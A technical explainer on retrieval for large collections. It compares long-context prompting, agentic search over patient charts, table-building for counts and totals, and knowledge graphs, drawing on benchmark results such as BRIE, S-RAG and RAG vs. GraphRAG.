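A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accept about a million tokens, which is enough for many complete charts. A long-context system adds notes to the prompt from newest to oldest until the window is full. Because it doesn't use a retriever, a needed note can't be left out for ranking too low in a search, and the model sees all the included notes together.

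Even with a long context window, the oldest notes in the longest charts are left out, and the hospital pays for every token each time someone asks a question. The model may also overlook a fact among hundreds of similar notes.

### How an agent searches a chart

In agentic retrieval, the model controls the search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a fixed program that searches several times. An agent can change how it searches based on what it has just read, as BioRAG does when it switches databases.

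The agent in BRIE, a benchmark built at Stanford, is a typical example. Suppose a doctor asks which treatments a patient has tried for a rash and whether they worked:

1. The system gives the model the question, the number and types of notes in the chart, and the dates they cover.
2. The model writes a plan. It might look for dermatology notes from the past five years that contain "rash".
3. It runs a search by keyword, note type and date. The search returns a list of matching notes, newest first, with the first 100 characters of each.
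4. The model opens a note in full or requests a summary of several. One note may mention a cream by name, which gives it a new search term.
5. It updates its draft answer. The system discards the text of the notes but keeps the draft and the model's reasoning, so the prompt stays short.
6. The model returns to step 3 or decides that the draft is complete.

Step 4 is what a single search lacks, as in the Alder example.

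The weak point of repeated search is the decision to stop. If the model has found two treatments, nothing in those notes shows that a third exists. Tang and colleagues observe that any stopping rule can end the search one round too early. BRIE allowed up to 300 steps, and no search came near that limit. Opus 4.7 averaged about four steps and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about six, so the models always stopped because they judged the answer complete.

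### How BRIE measures missing facts

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) introduced BRIE to find out what each approach leaves out. The team started from the note a doctor writes when admitting a patient to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted dated facts from all earlier notes and removed repeats. It then used the admission note to write questions the admitting doctor might ask, with answers based only on the earlier facts.

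Fifteen physicians checked the question-answer pairs, with two reviewing each pair. The final set has 508 questions about 68 patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. Of the questions, 276 are single-hop and 232 are multi-hop, joining facts from different visits. A question could stay in the set if at least one reviewer found no fault with the answer. Both reviewers accepted the answer for only 308 questions, so some of the reference answers are open to dispute.

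The researchers tested nine models with four set-ups and two Claude models with a fifth:

- **Recent notes.** The prompt contains the newest notes, up to the limit of the model's context window.
- **Recent notes, 180,000 tokens.** The same, with one limit for all models.
- **BM25.** A single lexical search returns 50 passages of up to 4,000 characters.
- **Dense.** A single dense search returns 50 passages of the same size.
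- **Agent.** The model runs the loop described above.

They split each reference answer and each response into single facts and calculated two scores:

fact recall = reference facts that the response covers / all reference facts

fact precision = response facts that the reference answer covers / all response facts

Suppose the reference answer about a urinary infection has four facts: the month, the bacterium and two antibiotics. A response gives the month and both antibiotics but not the bacterium, and adds two true details about the hospital stay. Its recall is 3/4 (75%) and its precision is 3/5 (60%). Low precision can therefore result from extra detail rather than errors.

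A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, judged which facts matched. On recall, it agreed with two human annotators slightly less than they agreed with each other. The recall scores may be a little too high because its instructions were lenient. For example, a response that mentioned a hospital visit could get credit for the drugs given during it, and events dated two weeks apart could count as the same event.

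### What BRIE found

Fact recall for each model and set-up was as follows:

| Model | Recent notes | Recent, 180,000 tokens | BM25 | Dense | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 79.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 74.7% | 74.6% | 67.3% | 76.4% | – |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 74.8% | 75.4% | 68.2% | 75.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 72.2% | 67.1% | 75.3% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74.6% | 74.2% | 67.0% | 75.2% | – |
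| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.3% | 68.6% | 65.2% | 74.9% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 69.6% | 64.4% | 72.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.3% | 67.9% | 61.7% | 71.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 42.5% | 43.2% | 50.0% | 61.7% | – |

The best combination, Opus 4.7 with dense retrieval, missed about a fifth of the reference facts. The paper's text reports the best recall as 78% and the loss as roughly a quarter. None of these models is among the leading ones of late 2026.

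Dense retrieval matched or slightly beat supplying the recent notes for most models, while using 69% fewer tokens on average. It helped the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the most, raising its recall by 19 points. A shorter prompt seems to partly offset a small model's difficulty with long text.

Searching the records costs much less than using long context. With Opus 4.7, dense retrieval cost about $0.25 per question and the agent about $0.13. A full context window would cost $5.00, but many charts do not fill it. The total saving that Cahoon and colleagues report for dense retrieval implies that the recent notes cost an average of about $1.90 per question.

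The models rarely invented facts. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in their responses were supported by the chart. However, a fact counted as supported if any note backed it, so an old dose could count even if a later note had changed it.

The losses were concentrated in certain questions. This table shows how far recall fell for multi-hop questions compared with single-hop ones, and for questions with evidence more than 180,000 tokens back in the chart:

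| Set-up | Multi-hop questions | Distant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recent, 180,000 tokens | 10 points | 25 points |
| Recent notes | 12 points | 16 points |
| Dense | 13 points | No significant fall |
| BM25 | 14 points | No significant fall |
| Agent | 20 points | No significant fall |

A search can find a note from ten years ago as easily as one from last week, but retrieval did not solve the problem of combining facts. Even a model with the recent notes in its prompt lost 12 points on multi-hop questions, so part of the difficulty lies in choosing and combining facts the model has already been given.

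The agent's 20-point loss was measured on only the two Claude models, while the other rows average all nine, so the table does not prove that agentic search widens the gap. But the agent also had lower overall recall than dense retrieval, by 8.5 points for Opus and 10.8 for Haiku. It did about as well as BM25, which also matches words. The repeated searches seem to have added little to what one keyword search could find.

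### Why a missing fact is harder to notice than an invented one

Omissions are harder to catch than invented facts. If a system invents a fact, a doctor can open the cited note to check it, and a program can compare the claim with the chart. A doctor can find an omission only by going through the chart, which is the work the system was supposed to save.

One BRIE question was about a patient's history of pancreatitis. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the recent notes in its prompt, correctly described episodes linked to alcohol in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's level of lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. A doctor who checked every sentence of the answer would find no errors but could still be misled about the cause of the patient's pain.

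Citations offer little protection against mistaken answers. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had reviewers check the sources an agent cited for 96 answers about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Among the answers that differed from the specialists' consensus, the cited documents fully supported 50% to 62%, depending on the difficulty of the question. Some of those answers were defensible, but a reader who checked only the citations would have accepted the mistaken ones too.

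### How far BRIE's results apply

BRIE covers a single hospital system and only patients with at least 100 earlier notes. The researchers generated 1,000 new questions from admissions in 2026, and Qwen 3.5 27B had an average recall of 70% on them, compared with 73% on the original questions. The results therefore seem stable over time, but another hospital may write its notes differently.

The benchmark also leaves out structured data such as laboratory tables and medication lists, which a working system could query directly. BRIE's agent could search only by keyword, so an agent with dense retrieval might have done better.

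Some apparent omissions are differences of opinion about what to include. Physicians accepted at least one other reading for 87 of 100 sampled questions. When the researchers scored each response against whichever valid answer matched it best, recall rose by 12 points on average. Part of that rise is automatic, because the best of several scores cannot be lower than the original. The scores also give every fact the same weight, so missing a drug allergy lowers a score as much as missing the date of a routine scan.

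### Searching by event and time

A retriever can also account for when events happened. *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) does this for structured records, in which each entry has a type, a value and a date. It predicts outcomes, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, rather than answering questions about the chart.

EHR-RAG groups numerical results by test, so that all of a patient's haemoglobin values form one series. It selects the tests that matter for the prediction and keeps their latest values. For entries in words, it combines similarity with a score for time:

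score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × time score

time score = max( exp(−a / A), exp(−b / B) )

Here a is the time between the entry and the prediction, and b is the time between the patient's first record and the entry. A and B set how quickly the score falls, and α sets the weight given to similarity. The time score is high at both ends of the record and low in the middle, because the first signs of a disease can matter as much as the latest ones.

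For example, suppose α is 0.7 and A and B are both 180 days. An entry made 30 days after the first record, with a similarity of 0.5, scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.60. An entry five years from either end, with a similarity of 0.7, scores 0.49. The early entry ranks higher although it matches the query less well. That could be a mistake if the middle entry is the only record of a recurrence.

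The system then asks the model whether the evidence is sufficient and, if it isn't, searches for one missing aspect at a time. It does this twice, once for evidence that the outcome will occur and once for evidence that it won't, and the model weighs the two sides. With GPT-5, the results were as follows. The score, macro-F1, gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones:

| Prediction | Best other method with GPT-5 | EHR-RAG |
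|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay | 66.5 | 70.2 |
| Return within 30 days | 49.6 | 60.9 |
| Heart attack | 59.8 | 76.3 |
| Severity of anaemia | 32.4 | 44.1 |

The average gain was 10.8 points. Cao and colleagues then removed parts of the system on two of the tasks. Removing the repeated search lowered the score by 2.0 points for long stays and 2.6 for anaemia, and removing the search for both sides lowered it by 2.6 and 5.5. They removed the handling of event types and of time together, so it is unclear whether favouring both ends of the record helped. A general-purpose search loop without these additions beat a single search on two of the four tasks and did worse on the other two.

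Other tests of time-aware retrieval have had mixed results. When Xiang and colleagues favoured recent records in a single search, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.6% on questions that needed one fact, but fell from 56.8% to 54.5% on questions that needed evidence from widely separated dates.

Sahoo and colleagues instead reserved a share of the search results for each three-month period. Their system had to fill in 11 milestones, such as the start of the second treatment, for each of 20 cancer patients. It filled in 53.8% of them, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary search, but used about ten times as much evidence. In a pilot with five patients and equal amounts of evidence, spreading the search over time brought no reliable gain. The researchers had no correct timelines for comparison, so they could not tell how many of the dates were right.

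### Whether stronger agents close the gap

Better agents can narrow the accuracy gap between simple questions and those that require combining several records, but they still make many mistakes on the harder ones. They may also use several times as many tokens as a single search.

Moll and colleagues' agent had more help than the one in BRIE. It could filter documents by type and date, look up laboratory values and run clinical calculators. It also had a library of "skills", written instructions for answering particular kinds of question. Four oncologists and a senior haematologist supplied the reference answers to 469 questions about 100 patients. All the systems used the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, and the scores show how well they agreed with the specialists:

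| Questions | Single search | Repeated search | As much of the record as fits | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.5% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| Hardest | 48.9% | 55.4% | 55.7% | 65.1% |

On simple lookups, the agent scored 86.1%, about one point more than the long-context model. On the hardest questions, which required applying clinical criteria to documents from several dates, scores fell by 21 points for the agent and about 29 for the long-context model.

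Most of the agent's advantage came from its skills. Without them, its overall score fell to 76.6%, less than one point above long context, while removing any other single part lowered it by at most 0.4 points. On the hardest questions, the agent often found the right documents but combined them wrongly, which further searching would not fix. Its advantage was smaller with the two strongest of the five models tested. In one run, 33 of its 469 answers contained a clinically significant error.

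Xiang and colleagues also found that an agent did best, averaging 64.2% with three Qwen 3.5 models, compared with 59.6% for reading the whole record and 58.9% for a single search. The agent scored only 1.7 points lower on questions that needed evidence from distant dates than on those that needed one fact. But the same models averaged about 75% when given only the relevant evidence, so the agent made up only about 30% of the difference between that score and the score for reading the whole record. The agent used 35,800 tokens per question, more than the whole record and about eight times as many as the single search.

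The type of question may explain why this agent did well and BRIE's did not. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly once it has found enough evidence, without finding all of it. BRIE deducts marks for every missing fact, so stopping the search early lowers the score more.

Training might teach agents when to stop searching. Tang and colleagues describe systems such as Search-R1, which learn to search through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. A reward based only on the final answer does not show which searches were useful, so newer methods also reward individual steps. *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a medical agent on questions that need many searches. Those questions concern medical knowledge, though, and a patient's chart poses a different problem because no reference book lists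 what it should contain.

A fixed form can make some omissions visible, because a doctor can see which fields are blank and check the record for them. At the Essen hospital, Çinar-Koraş and colleagues had an agent fill in 74 fields for each of 99 patients with lymphoma, and physicians compared the entries with the records. They accepted 96.5% of the 7,326 entries and found no invented values. The agent left 2,886 fields empty, and in 92 of them it had missed an existing value.

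The agent did worst on facts that depend on the order of events. Physicians accepted 98.6% of its choices from fixed lists but only 84.3% of its dates. They accepted the treatment timeline, a table of a patient's successive treatments, for only 59 of the 99 patients. In the tables they rejected, the agent had left out rows, added wrong ones or guessed dates.

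## Turning documents into tables for counts, totals and comparisons

Some questions concern a whole collection of documents rather than one patient or case. A procurement manager may want the average value of a firm's contracts, and a lawyer may want every judgment that cites a certain statute. These are aggregate questions, which need a count, total, average, highest or lowest value, or complete list over many records. A single missing record can make the answer wrong, and most of these questions need exact arithmetic.

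A database can do the arithmetic if it has a table with one row for each document. The language model only has to fill in the table beforehand and turn the user's question into a query.

### Why retrieving more passages is not enough

The builder of a retrieval system cannot know in advance how many passages an aggregate question will need. To find the oldest contract, a system has to check all of them, because any contract it skips might be the oldest. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, wrote more than 13,000 questions about some 2,000 real CVs. Of these, 42.6% need more than 20 documents, even though the researchers had removed every question that needs more than 50.

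Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, show how missing records can distort an average. They asked for the average number of goals per football World Cup, using 22 Wikipedia pages, one for each tournament. The correct answer is 123.64. A dense search for the top 40 passages covered only 13 tournaments, and the model answered 133.8. A second system could fit only eight pages into the prompt and answered 119.25. Both models did the division correctly, so the working looked sound.

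Raising k until the prompt contains everything solves the coverage problem only for small collections, and the model still has to calculate. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro aggregate questions about company reports, universities and property, using collections of different sizes:

| Collection size | Everything in the prompt | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 80.2% | 55.9% |
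| 1 million tokens | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| 4 million tokens | Too long | 2.4% |
| 10 million tokens | Too long | 1.2% |

For most of the two largest collections, the search returned fewer passages than there were documents, so the model could not answer correctly. Even with the entire smallest collection in its prompt, it got one question in five wrong. Newer models probably calculate more reliably, but a collection of 10 million tokens still won't fit in a context window of one million. A human expert also struggled, answering 9 of 12 questions on the smallest collections and none of the 12 on collections of 4 million tokens, with 90 minutes for each.

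### How S-RAG builds and queries a table

Koshorek and colleagues' system, S-RAG (short for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation), does most of its work before anyone asks a question:

1. **Schema.** The builder supplies 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions. From these, a language model writes a schema, the list of fields that the table will have. Each field gets a name, a type such as number or text, a description and some example values. The model revises this list over several rounds.
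2. **Records.** The model reads every document in the collection and fills in one value for each field, or leaves it blank. A program checks that each value has the right type.
3. **Storage.** The system puts the records into a table that it can query in SQL, the standard database language. It also summarises each column, listing the lowest, highest and average value for numbers and every distinct value for text.
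4. **Query.** When a question arrives, the model receives it with the schema and the column summaries, and translates it into SQL.
5. **Answer.** The database runs the query over all the rows, and the model puts the result into words.

When the table has no field for what the user wants to know, a hybrid version of S-RAG uses the table only to narrow the search. For example, if someone asks which French contracts allow arbitration in Singapore and the table has no arbitration field, the system uses the table to find all the French contracts, then runs an ordinary passage search within them.

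### Five contracts and one wrong number

Suppose a firm has five contracts, and the schema describes one field simply as "the fee". The model extracts these values:

| Contract | Governing law | Fee in the contract | Fee in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | England | £40,000 a year | 40,000 |
| B | England | £2,500 a month | 2,500 |
| C | France | £90,000 a year | 90,000 |
| D | England | £55,000 a year | 55,000 |
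| E | England | £25,000 a year | 25,000 |

A manager asks for the total yearly value of the contracts under English law. The model translates this correctly:

SELECT SUM(fee) FROM contracts WHERE law = 'England'

The database returns a total of £122,500. The correct total is £150,000, because contract B costs £30,000 a year. The same mistake lowers the average from £37,500 to £30,625 and makes B look like the cheapest contract when E is. The database still counts the contracts correctly and identifies the most expensive one.

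A blank would also have made the total wrong, because SQL skips blank fields when it adds up a column. Leaving out B's fee would have given £120,000 with no warning. The query above would also have missed contract E if the model had recorded its governing law as "English law". The column summaries help with inconsistent wording because they list both wordings, so the model can include both in its query.

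A better description of the field, such as "fee in pounds per year, with monthly fees multiplied by 12", would probably have prevented the error. Koshorek and colleagues found a much larger error in their tests. Their system described a field only as the company's capital expenditure, then recorded both one million and one billion as 1.

### What S-RAG gained

Koshorek and colleagues tested S-RAG on three collections. Hotels has 350 invented hotel pages and 193 questions. World Cup has the 22 tournament pages and either 83 or 88 questions, as the paper gives both numbers. FinanceBench is an existing set of 360 long financial documents, from which they used 50 questions that its makers had classed as aggregate. A language model compared each answer with the reference answer:

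| System | Hotels | World Cup | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval, top 40 passages | 33.1% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| As many documents as fit in the prompt | 47.3% | 44.1% | 4.0% |
| OpenAI's file search | 18.4% | 56.6% | 59.3% |
| S-RAG with an inferred schema | 51.8% | 76.9% | 23.4% |
| S-RAG with a given schema | 89.9% | 85.6% | 72.5% |

The first two systems used o3, a stronger reasoning model than the GPT-4o behind S-RAG, so the choice of model does not explain S-RAG's lead. OpenAI's file search could search several times but still did worst on Hotels. Koshorek and colleagues say this is because the model could not tell when it had found everything, the same weakness that limits agents searching patient charts.

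Hotels is the most informative of the three tests. From memory alone, o3 answered 71.2% of the World Cup questions, more than dense retrieval did, but only 4.9% of the Hotels questions. The hotel pages total about 209,000 tokens, so a large part of them should have fitted into o3's prompt, but o3 still got more than half of the questions wrong. FinanceBench questions usually need only one document, so its results are weak evidence about totals over many records.

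The quality of the schema mattered most. On Hotels, scores were 38 points higher with a given schema than with an inferred one. On FinanceBench, the inferred schema did far worse than ordinary retrieval, because it lacked some fields and described others too vaguely to keep the units consistent.

The results with a given schema are a best case, because that schema contained every field needed for the test questions. The hotel pages also suit the method unusually well, since a program generated them from a table. Still, Koshorek and colleagues needed only a few hours to write the given schema, which is little work for a firm that asks the same kinds of question every month.

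The hybrid version scored 70.2% across all 150 FinanceBench questions, against 67.7% for dense retrieval, a difference of about four questions. It also relied on a schema supplied to it.

### Catching wrong values before they enter a total

Even a low rate of extraction errors matters when a total uses many rows. If each row has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a total over 100 rows has about a 37% chance of being error-free (0.99^100). Many errors will be small, but mistaking millions for billions in one row can outweigh everything else in the column.

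In *Relational Deep Dive*, Chao, Guan and colleagues (2025) found that up to 30% of the rows a language model extracted from difficult collections were wrong. Their system trains small classifiers to detect likely mistakes from the model's internal activity as it writes each value, and sends doubtful values to stronger models or a person. This brought the error rate below 1%, but part of the improvement can come from human work. The method also needs a model whose internal activity the builder can read.

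A simpler check is whether models agree with each other. To prepare the reference answers for *CorpusQA*, Lu and colleagues had three models extract each value several times and kept it only if a clear majority agreed. People then checked 1,000 records from each of two subject areas and agreed with 94.1% and 99.0% of them. Other reviewers examined the disagreements and found the models right every time. But the researchers discarded any document on which the models could not agree. A firm that needs a complete total would have to send those documents to a person instead.

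### Questions nobody planned for

A table can only answer questions about the fields it contains. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* that fixed schemas take a lot of resources to fill, often produce poor records and leave out properties that users later ask about. Their example is "How many papers apply to the legal domain?", which a table cannot answer if nobody recorded each paper's domain. The system they tested on this question stores its facts in a graph, so their criticism of tables like S-RAG's is not based on a direct comparison.

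Their own system, DFA, has no schema. It first clarifies ambiguous questions, then filters the passages with keywords such as "legal" and "law". It keeps the discarded passages so it can return to them if a filter was too strict. Finally, a language model checks the remaining passages in batches and merges duplicate entries.

Zhu and colleagues tested DFA on AGGBench, a set of 362 questions whose answers must include everything in 45 research papers that meets certain conditions. With GPT-4o-mini, DFA kept 62% of the passages needed as evidence, compared with 10% for the best of ten other systems. These figures fell to 21% and 9% after the researchers added thousands of unrelated passages. Using the newer Gemini 3 Flash raised DFA's share from 21% to 49%.

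The counts alone were misleading. On the larger collection, DFA's answers were off by 3.2 on average and basic retrieval's by only 2.3, even though basic retrieval had found less than 1% of the evidence. More than half of the benchmark's questions have a correct answer of five or less, so a small guess is often close. Anyone testing such a system should therefore ask for the list of items behind each count.

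*Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) also structures documents only when a question arrives. Its system, ScalableRAG, gives an agent tools for building named sets of documents. For the contract question above, the agent might search all the documents for "England", save the matches as a set, extract a fee from each with a text pattern and have a program add up the fees. After each step, the system reports how many documents matched and shows samples of those it excluded, so the agent can correct a bad pattern.

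Each set contains everything that matches its search pattern, but the pattern may not fit what the user meant. For example, a search for "English law" would miss a contract governed by "the laws of England and Wales". When Hasson and colleagues removed the saved sets but kept the search tools, the score on a smaller, 50-page version of Hotels fell from 71.7% to 38.4%.

On the full set of 350 hotels, with GPT-4.1 running every system, the results were as follows:

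| System | Score |
|---|---|
| ScalableRAG with a light index | 62.4% |
| ScalableRAG without an index | 56.0% |
| S-RAG with an inferred schema | 46.6% |
| A-RAG, an agent with keyword and dense search | 22.0% |
| Dense retrieval, top 100 passages | 14.0% |

Hasson and colleagues did not test S-RAG with a given schema, because their own system receives no such human help. Koshorek and colleagues reported 89.9% for that setup using a different model and judge, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a carefully written schema is better when the questions are predictable. ScalableRAG suits collections that change often or questions that come up only once.

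ScalableRAG also works on very large collections, but it was tested at that scale on a different kind of question. Hasson and colleagues added Wikipedia articles to a collection until it had a million documents, then asked 100 ordinary multi-hop questions, none of which required counts or totals over the whole collection. The version with a light index scored 84.5% and took about 14 seconds per question, while A-RAG scored 80.0% and took 213 seconds. Only the difference in speed is larger than the margin of error. Building the light index took less than five minutes, compared with about 16 hours for A-RAG's index. Without an index, ScalableRAG needed about 18 minutes per question.

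These tests do not show that the system can add up a million records. In a large collection, it normally does not save a new set of more than 1,000 documents and instead prompts the agent to narrow the search. Adding up 40,000 invoices would need another method, such as using a pattern that the system had indexed in advance.

A system can also combine the two approaches. *Structure-then-Query* (Lin, 2026) describes one that fills in a basic set of fields in advance and extracts a missing field only when a question needs it. It tries text patterns first, then small models, and uses a large model only for the few documents that remain. It saves the new values, so later questions about the same field take less computation.

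### When the documents describe different kinds of thing

S-RAG assumes that every document describes one thing of the same kind, such as a hotel or a job candidate, but a firm's files usually mix contracts, invoices and letters. S-RAG also leaves out lists and nested fields, such as the items on an invoice, because they would need more than one table.

Chao and colleagues give the example of finding the average treatment cost for each disease at hospitals in New York. Some documents give costs and others give hospital locations, so the system needs a table for each and has to join them on the hospital's name. If one document has "St Mary's" and another "Saint Mary's Hospital", the join may drop those costs without warning. If two hospitals share a name, it may assign costs to the wrong city. Joining on an official identifier, such as a hospital's registration number, is much safer.

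*Beyond Tables* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can fill in several linked tables from 203 long documents. GPT-5.4's F1 score for the cells it filled in was 80.1 on tables of things, such as companies, and 72.3 on tables of links, such as which company owns shares in which. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.9 and 63.2. The models received the correct tables of things before filling in the links, so their scores on links would probably be lower in practice. The documents were also artificial, written by a model from existing databases.

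Two or three linked tables are manageable if the identifiers are reliable. A knowledge graph may work better for questions that follow long chains of relations between many kinds of record.

### When to query an existing database

When a maintained database already holds the facts, as with the gene records that BioRAG uses, the system should query it directly. A hospital's laboratory values and a company's invoices are usually in a database.

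Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics*, measured the benefit with 755 questions about a type of solar cell. They gave Qwen3-14B, a small open model, eight passages from research papers, either alone or with SQL access to a table of 45,441 tested devices. Each pair of figures gives accuracy for papers from 2013 to 2021 and from 2022 to 2026:

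| Question | Passages only | Passages and SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in a named paper | 40% / 63% | 70% / 80% |
| List of papers | 0% / 0% | 60% / 44% |
| Highest value and its paper | 0% / 0% | 67% / 59% |
| Number of papers | 0% / 0% | 40% / 42% |
| Median of a group | 22% / 10% | 73% / 77% |
| Comparison of two groups | 8% / 8% | 14% / 10% |
| Change over time | 11% / 6% | 5% / 6% |

The comparison favours SQL because the researchers calculated the correct answers from the same table that the model queried. The search also had only the abstract for about four fifths of the papers. But even if the search had covered every full text, eight passages could not have given an exact count of hundreds of papers, so the zeros for counts are not surprising.

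The table was correct by definition, but the model still got most of the counts wrong because of how it translated the questions or used the results. Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. A researcher may ask about "SAM hole contacts" when the table lists only individual compounds such as Me-4PACz, so Han and colleagues gave the model a dictionary of such terms. They attribute the poor results on changes over time to the lack of a median function in their database software, which led the model to use averages instead.

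A larger model would probably write better queries, but a builder can also make the task easier, for example by adding a median function to the database. The system can show the query, the number of rows it used and the number of blank fields, so that someone who knows the data can spot a mistake. For a figure people need every month, such as the number of overdue invoices, a database specialist can write and test the query once, so that the model only has to fill in the dates.

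## Building a graph of entities and relations, and when it helps

Some collections mostly record connections, such as who owns a company, who directs its owner and which firm audits them both. A knowledge graph suits these collections better than a set of tables. It stores entities as nodes and relations as labelled links, so a program can follow these links from one record to the next without a new search query.

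If a maintained database such as a company register already holds the links, a builder can load them directly. Otherwise a language model has to extract them from text. Most research deals with graphs extracted this way, which contain whatever errors the model makes.

### Turning text into a graph

Building a graph from documents takes three steps:

1. **Extraction.** For each passage, a language model lists the entities and writes each relation as a triple, such as "Alder Ltd, owned by, Corvid Holdings".
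2. **Merging.** One company may appear as both "Corvid Holdings" and "CHL". The system either merges the two nodes or keeps both and joins them with a synonym link.
3. **Source pointers.** Each triple keeps a pointer to the passage it came from. The system can then give the answering model the original text, and staff can find every link that came from a withdrawn document.

The resulting graph is usually too large to check by hand. In *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a graph of about 104,000 nodes and 123,000 triples from 11,656 passages.

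Researchers call this whole family of methods GraphRAG, which is also the name of a system that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024.

### Following links from the question

HippoRAG and its successor HippoRAG2 start from the entities in the question and spread a score outwards through the graph. They use Personalized PageRank, which works like a random walk. At each step, a walker either jumps back to the starting entity, with probability α, or moves to a random neighbour. An entity's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

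score(v) = α × start(v) + (1 − α) × Σ_u score(u) / links(u)

The sum runs over the neighbours u of v, and links(u) is the number of links u has. If the question names one entity, start(v) is 1 for that entity and 0 for every other entity.

In the Alder example, the question is who directs the company that owns Alder Ltd. Suppose Ruth Hale directs Corvid Holdings, Owen Marsh directs Dunlin Holdings, and α is 0.5:

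| Entity | Score if Corvid owns Alder | Score if Dunlin owns Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Ltd | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Corvid Holdings | 0.333 | 0 |
| Ruth Hale | 0.083 | 0 |
| Dunlin Holdings | 0 | 0.333 |
| Owen Marsh | 0 | 0.083 |

Corvid's score in the first column, for example, is 0.5 × (0.583 + 0.083), because Alder and Ruth Hale are each linked only to Corvid.

A simple way to rank the passages is to add up the scores of the entities each one mentions. If Corvid owns Alder, the ownership record scores 0.917, Corvid's director record scores 0.417 and the other 999 director records score 0. The two records needed for the answer come first, and the ranking changes correctly if the owner changes. Flat retrieval cannot do this with one search. HippoRAG2 works similarly but adds the passages to the graph as nodes.

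This calculation doesn't use the labels on the links. If Corvid's record also named an auditor, the auditor would score the same as the director, and the language model would have to use the text to tell them apart. Other systems follow labelled links directly, such as "owned by" and then "directed by".

### Summarising clusters for broad questions

Some questions don't name an entity to start from, such as "What do these 5,000 complaints have in common?" For these, Microsoft's GraphRAG divides the graph into communities, groups of entities with many links to one another. It combines small communities into larger ones, and a language model writes a report on each.

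The system has two kinds of search. Global search uses the reports on the largest communities to answer a question. Local search finds the entities in the question and retrieves their neighbours, their relations and the reports on small communities. Local search could answer the Alder question, but a report on a thousand holding companies would probably leave out most of their directors. Exact counts need a table, because a report is not a reliable source for them.

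### Plain and graph retrieval on the same documents

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, compared these methods under the same conditions. Every method used the same documents, passages of about 256 tokens and the same embedding model. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers. The figures below are F1 scores for the first two question sets and accuracy for MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles:

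| Questions | Plain RAG | HippoRAG2 | Microsoft, local | Microsoft, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (one fact) | 64.8 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 60.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 45.2 |
| MultiHop-RAG: inference | 92.2 | 91.5 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| MultiHop-RAG: comparison | 57.6 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| MultiHop-RAG: order of events | 30.7 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| MultiHop-RAG: unanswerable | 96.0 | 85.7 | 80.1 | 19.3 |
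| MultiHop-RAG: all | 67.0 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 64.4 |

Plain retrieval was best for single facts, while HippoRAG2 and local search were slightly better on HotpotQA. Graphs gave a large gain only on questions about the order of events, where they added about 20 points.

Graphs also made the model less likely to flag unanswerable questions. With global search, it failed to flag four out of five of them. A clinic or law firm might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy on other questions to avoid these failures.

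Much of the graphs' advantage came from giving the model more text. Local search put an average of 9,770 retrieved tokens in the prompt, compared with 3,631 for plain retrieval. Han and colleagues therefore gave plain retrieval enough extra passages to match, this time with the larger Llama-3.1-70B writing the answers:

| MultiHop-RAG questions | Plain RAG | Plain RAG, same length | Microsoft, local |
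|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 94.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Comparison | 56.3% | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| Order of events | 25.7% | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| Unanswerable | 91.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| All | 65.8% | 71.0% | 71.2% |

The overall gap shrank from 5.4 points to 0.2. Local search still led by about five points on the order of events, so the graph did help there.

Using the stronger GPT-4o to extract the entities and relations produced a better graph and raised local search's overall accuracy to 75.1%, although the answering model recognised fewer of the unanswerable questions. The better graph made no overall difference when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers.

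A system that kept only the triples and discarded the text scored 25.0 on HotpotQA, less than half the score of plain retrieval. Only 65.8% of the correct answers appeared as entities in its graph, so extraction had already lost about a third of them.

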